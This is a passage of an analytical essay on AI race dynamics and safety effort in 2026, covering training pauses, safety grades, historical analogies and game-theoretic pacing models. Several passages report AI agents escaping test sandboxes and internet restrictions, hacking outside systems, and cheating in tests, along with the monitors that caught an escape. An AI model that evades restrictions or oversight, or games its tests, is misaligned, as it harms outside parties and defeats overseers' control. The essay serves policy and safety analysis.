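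The July incident also exposed a precaution that OpenAI had skipped. That spring, the company had told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators finished testing its latest model only after it was in broad use inside the company. The institute's reviewers recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand. Testing and monitoring agents inside the company were safety efforts that customers could not see, and OpenAI strengthened them after they had failed.

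Observers disagreed about OpenAI's motives. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists the cynical explanations: the leading developers wanted to shut out competitors, needed to control their spending before selling shares to the public, or had run out of compute. Siegler also allows that they may have been alarmed by what their models could do. A shortage of compute would explain a delay to a large training run, but not why OpenAI would use more compute for monitoring. The wish to look responsible before a share sale is harder to rule out, and it would still be a commercial reason to take precautions.

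Anthropic did not follow, saying that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet Anthropic's own review of its hacking tests that summer found three cases in which its models had reached systems outside the test, as described in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. Anthropic responded by suspending non-essential training and freezing the settings of some of its training environments, according to the same report. The two companies therefore differed less than their public statements implied.

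OpenAI stopped again in September. On September 20, an agent in training found a way past restrictions on its internet access, even though the run's reward system penalized such escapes. 北京商报 reports that on September 25, OpenAI announced it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The monitoring system had raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the escape, and staff had stepped in soon afterwards, so at least one of the safeguards OpenAI expanded in August worked. 北京商报 also reports that OpenAI abandoned the training run and planned to start a new one.

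The pause did not affect ChatGPT or the paid service through which businesses use OpenAI's models. OpenAI lost research time and the compute it had put into the abandoned run, but no sales in the short term. Astra's release came later than it might have, but by December OpenAI was selling an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra. These cases show that a leading developer will accept weeks of delay for safety, but not whether it would accept a year's delay or withdraw a model that customers were already paying for.

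Some of the changes since then are permanent. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and was designed to stop it even if the system itself fails. Other changes are still plans. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the second pause ended, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Its stated aspiration is for this documentation to become a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence of the kind that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI also expects to need more pauses, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

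### Warnings from inside

In September 2026, The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* reported that a series of former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had publicly said these companies did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted. Jacob Coxon made the same complaint more strongly, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives.

People who leave a company in protest are not a fair sample of its staff, since employees who are satisfied with its precautions have less reason to write about those precautions. The leading developers employ thousands of people, and nobody publishes how often safety researchers leave compared with their colleagues. But silence is not good evidence of satisfaction. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they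 had already earned. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index criticized Meta for enforcing such an agreement against a former employee.

People still at the companies also gave warnings. According to OpenAI, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" about rapidly advancing AI, including its potential to improve itself. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slowdown that autumn. Such statements can be good publicity, since they imply that the product is very powerful. But some Anthropic investors evidently thought the warnings were bad for business. They wanted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone them down, according to a report cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

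Leike's 2024 complaint was more informative than most of these statements because it named something OpenAI had promised that his team had not received. A general charge that a company isn't serious about safety is much harder to check.

### Grades for nine companies

The most systematic comparison is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose fourth edition appeared in July 2026. The institute collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, such as how companies test for dangerous abilities and how they protect whistleblowers, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). Each company's overall score is the average across the six areas.

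| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
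| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

"Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, including plans to keep it under control. This was the industry's weakest area. The reviewers credited some research and monitoring but judged it "entirely inadequate".

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but the index also rewards disclosure. Taking part in the survey is one of its 37 indicators, and the answers give reviewers more to credit. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, can't verify what companies tell it, and has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice.

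Mistral objects that the index penalizes companies that let anyone download their models. It told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that open models check the power of a few companies (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). But people who download such a model can also remove its safeguards, and the company can't take the model back afterwards.

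Critics can also question whether the graders are neutral. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This affects some of the indicators as well as the grades. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company could invest heavily in safety and still oppose such a ban.

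The index is more useful for comparing companies than for judging whether the industry does too little. The reviewers grade against their own absolute standards, without considering what each precaution would cost or how much harm it would prevent, so a C doesn't show that a company neglects safety in the sense of doing less than society would want. The broad ranking has some support from evidence that doesn't depend on disclosure, since Gray Swan's tests found far less cheating by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models than by xAI's. Small differences in grade mean little. For example, OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score is only 0.02 below the value of a C+.

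### What developers spend on safety

No leading developer publishes the share of its staff or compute it gives to safety. The Future of Life Institute asked companies roughly how many full-time technical employees worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on the immediate safety of its products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of research but gave no headcounts.

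The partial figures are easy to misread. OpenAI's estimate of 20% for monitoring is a share of the compute used by the monitored models. If those models used a quarter of the company's compute, monitoring would add only about 5% to the total. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work after its models escaped their tests. The transfer is substantial, but reliability work can also mean keeping a paid service running, and the report gives no duration for the transfer.

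The largest sum comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to OpenAI. In its answers to the institute, OpenAI cited the foundation's initial commitment of $25 billion to curing disease and making society more resilient to AI. The foundation plans to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year of March 2026. OpenAI did not say how much would go to each area. Grants to outside organizations also don't slow the company's own research or make its models safer before release.

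Even a published figure for the share of resources devoted to safety would need a clear definition. Training an agent not to cheat makes it both safer and a better product, so one developer might count the work as safety and another as capability. A company could then report a higher share than its rival without taking any more care.

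## Whether competition is the cause

OpenAI and Anthropic weakened some of their safety promises while they were competing hard with each other, as the race models predict, but that doesn't show that competition was the cause. Competition is the cause only to the extent that the same developer would have put more effort into safety if it had no rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides a developer's incentive to race into impatience for the benefits of AI, external harm that the developer ignores, and the contest with other developers, which is the only one of the three that would disappear without rivals.

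### Other explanations

A developer's leaders may drop precautions because they believe the risk is low. They would then do so whether or not a rival was close behind, and would restore the precautions when they learned of a danger. OpenAI did increase its monitoring after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown, which would be odd if they thought the risk was low. Such a belief may explain a particular decision, such as shortening the tests of one model, better than it explains developers' overall record.

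Governments that worry about China may press developers to move faster. If so, safety effort would fall when officials pressed hardest, even at a developer with no close commercial rival, and a truce between American companies would do little to raise it. The timing of the known cases doesn't help much to distinguish this pressure from commercial competition. Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause in February 2026, at about the time of its dispute with the Pentagon, so it was under pressure from both its government and its rivals. But that dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not how fast Anthropic developed it.

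Some founders may want to be first for fame, or because they trust nobody else with the technology. They would race their rivals even if winning earned them nothing. A nonprofit run by such people would take the same safety shortcuts as a company, and limiting profits would change little.

Perhaps researchers don't yet know how to make advanced AI much safer, so more money would achieve little. In that case, a developer without rivals would spend about as much on safety research as it does now until better methods appeared. Jan Leike's team at OpenAI evidently thought more resources would help, since it asked for more compute and complained when it didn't get it. Immature methods also can't explain why a developer would hurry, because a company that doesn't know how to make a model safe can still delay it and has reason to test it for longer.

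The old promises may have been badly designed. Developers wrote the first of them in 2023, when they had little experience of the models the promises would cover. If bad design were the only cause, developers would have replaced the unworkable rules with others that protected the public equally well, and their safety effort would not have fallen. Anthropic's new clause doesn't fit this explanation well, because it makes delay depend on the size of the company's lead. Anthropic's chief science officer also cited competitors as the reason for the change. That is useful evidence, though a company might rather blame its rivals than admit it changed its mind.

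More than one of these explanations could be true, and they can be hard to separate even in principle. Someone who needs to move fast because of rivals has a motive to believe the risk is low, so competition may partly cause even a sincere belief that it is low.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had volunteers race each other for money. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company developing a new technology against one other participant, under these rules:

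- In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half.
- Two Safe choices earn 1 point each, and two Unsafe choices earn 2 points each. If the choices differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. From then on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round.
- The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. If the players tie, they share the prize.
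- A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and nothing else differed between groups. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, players who never change their choice can expect to earn the following number of points:

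| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One always Unsafe, one always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | Unsafe 109.4, Safe 5.4 | 61.2 each |
| 60% | 59 each | Unsafe 48.6, Safe 5.4 | 27.2 each |
| 90% | 59 each | Unsafe 12.2, Safe 5.4 | 6.8 each |

At 10%, two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones, so choosing Unsafe needs no special explanation. At 60% and 90%, two careful players earn far more, but participants still chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, compared with 64% in the 10% group. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's taste for gambling would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but the data supported neither prediction.

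They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that participants copied their opponents. If a participant who had just played Safe had a 50% chance of playing Unsafe next when the opponent had also played Safe, that chance would rise to about 65% when the opponent had played Unsafe. But some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. In a statistical model that accounts for this, the chance rises only to about 57%, and the increase narrowly misses statistical significance.

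The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players have just played Safe, being one step behind raises the chance of playing Unsafe to about 57% for a player who would otherwise have a 50% chance. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the model leaves out each participant's first choice. When both have just played Unsafe, the same model implies that being one step behind lowers that 50% chance to about 45%.

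Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that having one made people less careful. That would require a comparison group who faced the same risks and rewards but raced only against a clock. Paid volunteers are also a poor substitute for companies. They played for a few pounds over about 20 minutes, without a board, lawyers or regulators. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Players also saw what their opponent had chosen, whereas a developer sees a rival's products but rarely its precautions. The experiment makes it more believable that executives match a rival's risks, but it can't be used to estimate how strongly they do so.

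*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which cites the experiment, argues that competition does not always reduce safety and that researchers have to establish its effects in each setting. They have done this in a few industries with much better records than AI.

### Emissions tests in New York

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million car emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations couldn't attract customers by charging less, but they could do so by passing cars that should have failed. This pleased the owners but harmed the people who breathed the exhaust. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

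About 93% of cars passed. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by roughly 0.07 percentage points, which means that about one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. This is a small effect, and busy areas might differ from quiet ones in other ways. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at cases in which competition should have mattered less:

- Some stations tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. They did not become more lenient when they had more neighbors.
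- A stricter rule for cars from the 2001 model year onward made one common method of cheating harder. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 points, but made almost no difference to newer ones.
- Owners of luxury cars were less inclined to switch stations, and extra rivals had no clear effect on their results.

These comparisons are strong evidence that competition caused the leniency. Most new stations soon closed, and an extra rival raised the pass rate about four times as much at stations less than a year old as at established ones. However, new stations with few rivals nearby were stricter than average.

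Something similar could happen in AI with safety measures that customers don't pay for, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. New York State carried out nearly 7,000 audits of its stations in 2010, and audits and complaints led it to revoke 66 licenses and suspend 109. Competition still weakened the tests, except where cheating was difficult. An AI regulator might have the same trouble if it relied on tests that developers could easily manipulate.

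### Scientists who race for credit

People also rush when they have nothing to sell. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2024) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and want to be the first to publish them. Hill and Stein ranked the structures by how many citations they predicted each would attract, based on the protein's known features. Structures near the top were 60% more likely to involve a race between teams than those near the bottom. Scientists also finished the top-ranked structures more than two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

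The pattern was weaker among government-funded groups whose task was to cover a wide variety of structures and who cared less about publishing first. This suggests that the race lowered the quality, and that the difficulty of working on the most important proteins doesn't fully explain the pattern. If AI founders want credit as much as these scientists do, turning their companies into nonprofits would not make them slow down.

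Later teams made up for most of the poor work, usually by running a new experiment. In the published 2025 version of their paper, Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Although AI developers can also correct many faults after release, they could not undo a catastrophe.

### Airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared profits and accidents at 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. When an airline's operating margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, its accident rate the next year was about 7% lower. At the rates of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, so it probably doesn't arise because some airlines have managers who are good at both profit and safety.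 The link was clearest at the smaller airlines in the sample, and the largest showed no clear effect.

An airline can lose money because of a recession as well as competition, so low profit does not by itself show strong competition. The deregulation of 1978, which let American airlines compete on price, is a closer test. Rose recalls in a later review that many people feared the airlines' good safety record had depended on the old economic rules. The 1990 data show no increase in accident risk after deregulation.

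Later research found a more complicated link between profit and safety. According to Brigham Young University, a study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Airlines close to their profit target had more accidents, perhaps because a small saving could decide whether they reached it. Neither pattern applies easily to AI. Anthropic was losing money in early 2026, but its investors had supplied enough to pay for precautions that a failing airline could not afford.

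Aviation also has safeguards that AI largely lacks. The Federal Aviation Administration sets minimum standards and inspects airlines, which limits how much an airline under pressure can cut precautions. Crashes are hard to hide, and passengers, employees and insurers have reason to avoid an airline that has had them. Harm from AI is often harder to trace, so liability is a weaker restraint.

Airlines can also learn from small failures. In the early 1980s, the airlines in Rose's sample had about three accidents and reported 87 lesser incidents per million departures, or nearly 30 warnings for every accident. Anyone who works in American aviation can report a problem anonymously and without punishment, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025). Analysts pool the reports and look for signs of the next accident. A passenger's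 risk of dying on board a US airline is now less than 1 in 98 million. AI has small failures too, such as the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests, but developers largely decide how much to reveal about them. A catastrophe caused by a much more capable model might also look nothing like earlier incidents.

In an opinion article for Fortune, Hunt (2020), an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that businesses should worry less about regulation slowing them down and help develop the rules that AI needs in fields such as aviation and health care. Without such rules, Hunt wrote, a few companies would still try to use AI in these fields, at a greater risk of accidents, while most of the benefits stayed "always a few years away". In an industry like aviation, a company gains little by skipping safety work, because it cannot carry passengers until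 it has proved its system safe. Chatbots and coding agents reached their users without comparable approval, so their developers had more to gain from hurrying.

### Telling the explanations apart

Safety effort can be compared across models and companies if it is measured in a consistent way, for example by how long a developer tests a model or how much compute it spends on monitoring. The explanations lead to different expectations:

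| Explanation | Safety effort after a rival's release | Leaders and followers | Developers with little commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial competition | Falls | Followers do less | Do more |
| Leaders think the risk is low | Changes only if the release reveals something about the risk | No pattern | No difference |
| Governments press for speed | Falls if the rival is foreign | Depends on the government | No difference if officials press them too |
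| Founders want to be first | Falls | Followers do less | No difference |
| Safety methods are immature | No change | No pattern | Spend no more on research |
| Promises were badly designed | No change | No pattern | Revise their promises in the same way |

Surprise releases would be the best ones to study, because developers may prepare for a rival's expected release months in advance, but the necessary records are not public. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, points out that public records don't show whether Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 changed OpenAI's release schedule. Developers can react quickly. OpenAI started an effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. But that shows a change in research priorities, not a cut in safety work.

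Ding's mathematical model gives a reason not to rely on public warnings when studying the effects of competition. A developer that warns of a dangerous ability also reveals that it has probably made progress, which may lead a rival to speed up. Developers with the most valuable leads have the most to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often. A study of public warnings would therefore miss many of the cases where competition matters most.

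The AI Safety Index fits the idea that developers who are behind do less about safety, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the best grades. But these companies also have more money than most of the others and publish more, which could explain their grades. It would be better to compare each developer with itself as its position changes, as Rose does. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 seems to count against the idea, because Axios had put Anthropic ahead two months earlier, though OpenAI's unreleased Astra model may have restored its lead by August. Anthropic's new clause could provide a clearer test, because if the company means what it wrote, it should be more willing to delay a dangerous model when its lead is large.

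It is harder to find a developer under little commercial pressure. The equivalent of a station that tests only police cars would be a public laboratory that has leading models and doesn't compete for customers, but none exists. Google and Meta come closer than Anthropic because they earn most of their revenue from advertising, while Anthropic depends on selling its models. If dependence on sales were the main cause of neglect, Anthropic should have the lowest grade of the three, but it has the highest. Its founders' convictions may outweigh the commercial pressure, so the comparison is only weak evidence against the commercial explanation.

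Even complete records might not show whether competition is the cause, because there are so few developers. Bennett and colleagues studied more than 11,000 stations, and Rose used 726 yearly observations of airlines. Three years of records on the nine companies in the AI Safety Index would provide 27 yearly observations. Researchers could get a larger sample by comparing individual models, if developers published how long they tested each model and when they first planned to release it.

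## How an expected explosion changes the race, and whether developers can slow down together

A developer that expects an explosion has more reason to hurry, because a small lead could become very large. Suppose two developers improve their software in the same way, but one started three months earlier. If software doubles in quality every six months, the leader's will always be about 1.4 times as good as the follower's. In the earlier example of accelerating progress, where λ was 1.5 and β was 1, the leader's software would be 1.8 times as good after a year and almost five times as good after 18 months, so the same three-month delay would matter far more to customers. The calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader's products.

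A lead may be worth less than this suggests. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could reassure rival countries, cites Coates's conclusion that the only country with powerful AI would be unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. But a company needs a smaller advantage to win a market. Developers also act on what they expect, so a mistaken belief that a lead would be decisive would speed up the race as much as a correct one.

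An explosion would also leave less time for safety work. Chan and colleagues project that a year of progress at today's pace would eventually take about five weeks. During a three-week outside evaluation, AI would then advance as much as it now does in seven months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The other is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

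### Progress that customers can't see

Customers can't penalize faults in a model that a developer so far uses only in its own research, and faster progress would make this problem worse. Suppose a developer releases each model six months after its staff start using it. If progress became ten times faster, the internal model would be ahead of the public one by five years of progress at today's pace, so customers would be judging a much weaker system than the one doing the research.

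Staff can see the stronger system, but managers may not listen to them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Secrecy would probably grow too. As AI speeds up research, a rival could gain more from details like those Anthropic redacted from METR's report, so outsiders may learn least when an explosion is closest. Developers would also know less about each other, and one might rush because it wrongly believed another was ahead.

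### Gan's model of the race

Fear pulls the other way, since a disaster could ruin the developers along with everyone else. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan weighs that fear against the reward for being first. Three developers go through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. The hazard, or risk of catastrophe per month, is

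hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

- h is the danger of having a model of the current capability in use.
- k × speed is the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet.
- S is safety knowledge. It grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%.

A developer that slows down reaches each stage with more safety knowledge, but also spends longer exposed to the danger. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure. At full speed, the second half of the capability gain takes only the last three of 18 months, and Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in that half.

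Arriving a month later lowers a developer's expected payoff by 0.25% because profits come later, and by another 2.5% because it is less likely to win market leadership. If it counted the losses of all three developers, it would accept the delay if doing so cut the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added together) by at least 2.75 percentage points. But it counts only its own loss, a third of the total, so it demands a cut three times as large, or 8.25 points. A rule that slowed everyone equally would not change anyone's chance of winning, so another month of delay would be worthwhile for a cut of just 0.25 points.

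| What developers take into account | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize and their own losses | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize and everyone's losses | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Their own losses, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Everyone's losses, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The losses are those of the three developers only. The 37 months come from putting the 3.1% share into the paper's formula.)

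The common rule lowers the risk by 69 points. If the contest is removed first, that step accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. If developers first start counting each other's losses, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39%. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction. Neither order is more correct, because the two causes multiply each other. Ignoring rivals' losses triples the effect of the prize on a developer's choice.

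The model also shows how expecting an explosion could change the race. In the main version, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. If being first were twice as decisive, so that a year's lead multiplied the odds by six, developers would move all the compute they now use to serve customers into research, and the risk would rise to 81%. If being first were half as decisive, they would use 8% of their compute for research, and the risk would fall to 49%.

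All these figures depend on assumed inputs. Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that based the numbers on judgment. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore calculates how strong the contest would have to be for developers to race that fast despite so much danger, rather than measuring how strong it is.

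If the full-speed risk is 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed second, an average of 44%. If the risk is below about 12%, impatience and disregard for rivals' losses are enough to explain the race in this model, even without the contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, which is below that threshold, although the surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff.

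### One developer's restraint, and the effect of publishing everything

If one developer cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves, because two of the three developers are still racing and a catastrophe at either would ruin all three. A voluntary promise by all of them would not last, since each would gain by speeding up again. A binding rule would do much less if it were mild. The best rule that delayed the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months would leave a 47% risk.

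In Gan's model, developers would slow down to the common rule's pace if they all published every capability finding immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also advance all three companies equally. The developer would receive a third of the benefit of its own work and bear a third of the danger, so it would no longer gain by ignoring its rivals' losses. This result depends on complete and immediate publication. A delay of a few months would restore part of the head start, and developers could keep their best work private. The model also covers only the danger of AI escaping its developers' control, not the danger of people misusing the published findings.

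Automated safety research could reduce the danger without any agreement. Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows at the same monthly rate however capable AI becomes, so the main results leave this possibility out. If safety research were twice as productive and developers kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 32%. Developers would respond by racing faster, which would raise the risk to 44% but preserve most of the reduction.

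### When fear of disaster is enough

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one pace and sticks to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety research advances at its own steady speed, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk while both firms stay within what safety research can handle, but if either goes beyond it, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can race at top speed, or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

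Some made-up numbers show when each is stable. Suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed. A firm that races adds 40 percentage points to its own annual profit growth and takes 30 from its rival's. If both race, profits grow by 10% a year, and if both pace, by 5%. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up 20 points of growth. If the risk beyond the safety limit is constant, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these results:

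| Yearly risk of disaster beyond the safety limit | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Both race |
| 5% to 20% | Both race or both pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 20% | Both pace |

In the middle row, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither will slow down if it expects the other to race. This differs from the earlier example of two firms and one prize, in which speed was always the better choice. Here a credible agreement could be enough to slow both firms down, because each knows that breaking it would restart the race.

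Hidden capabilities weaken that threat. If a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, a year after building it, the rival could race in secret for that year and gain half a year's worth of full-speed progress before anyone responded. With a yearly risk of 6%, and firms that discount future profits by 12% a year, pacing is stable only if the delay is shorter than about 11 months. At a yearly risk of 10%, pacing could remain stable with a delay of more than four years. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the delay.

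Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. An explosion would make pacing harder if it raised the top speed of capability research and safety research didn't keep up. Firms would then have more to gain by racing, though racing would also be more dangerous. Both firms in the model know exactly where the safety limit is, which is an important and optimistic assumption. Real developers have trouble telling whether an AI model has crossed a threshold they wrote themselves.

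### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The number of signatories later reached 1,386. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they wanted the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now. According to the letter, no company or country will slow down alone because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation the same way.

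By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed that no developer had made its models controllable enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That month Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
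2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would have to help, because some such agreements are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. The order of the steps makes sense in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can trust an agreement only if they can see each other's progress.

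On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of AI development, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

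In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race. Even if audits persuaded every developer to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, all three would put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54%. A common rule with the same safety share would cut it to 4%. Outside auditors matter more in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where they could expose hidden progress. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may learn nothing from them.

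In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and powers to pace the most advanced development. The speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

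Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate, and supposes for the sake of argument that a self-improving AI is six generations away from a critical level of ability. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then total 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, closer to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

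### Trapped developers or protected incumbents

The simplest reading of these appeals is that developers feel trapped. Anthropic accepts a two-week wait on its own but wants the law to require everyone to wait two or three months. A company in the middle row of Fudenberg and Koh's table would behave this way, because it would gladly slow down if its rivals did too.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses regulation to serve its own interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the leading company set the pace, since that company would stay ahead if everyone slowed down equally.

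The support of Altman and Musk counts somewhat against this charge. In June, Axios had described both their companies as behind Anthropic, so they would gain less than Anthropic from keeping everyone in the same order. But both companies are also well established compared with any newcomer, and endorsing an essay does not commit them to anything.

Whether a rule would protect the leader depends on whom it restricts. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to models that advance the frontier of capabilities. A similar law would restrict the leaders most and give followers time to catch up, so a company interested only in protecting its lead would have little reason to request it. The charge of self-interest fits the proposed audits and risk assessments better, since they could burden smaller competitors without slowing the leader much.

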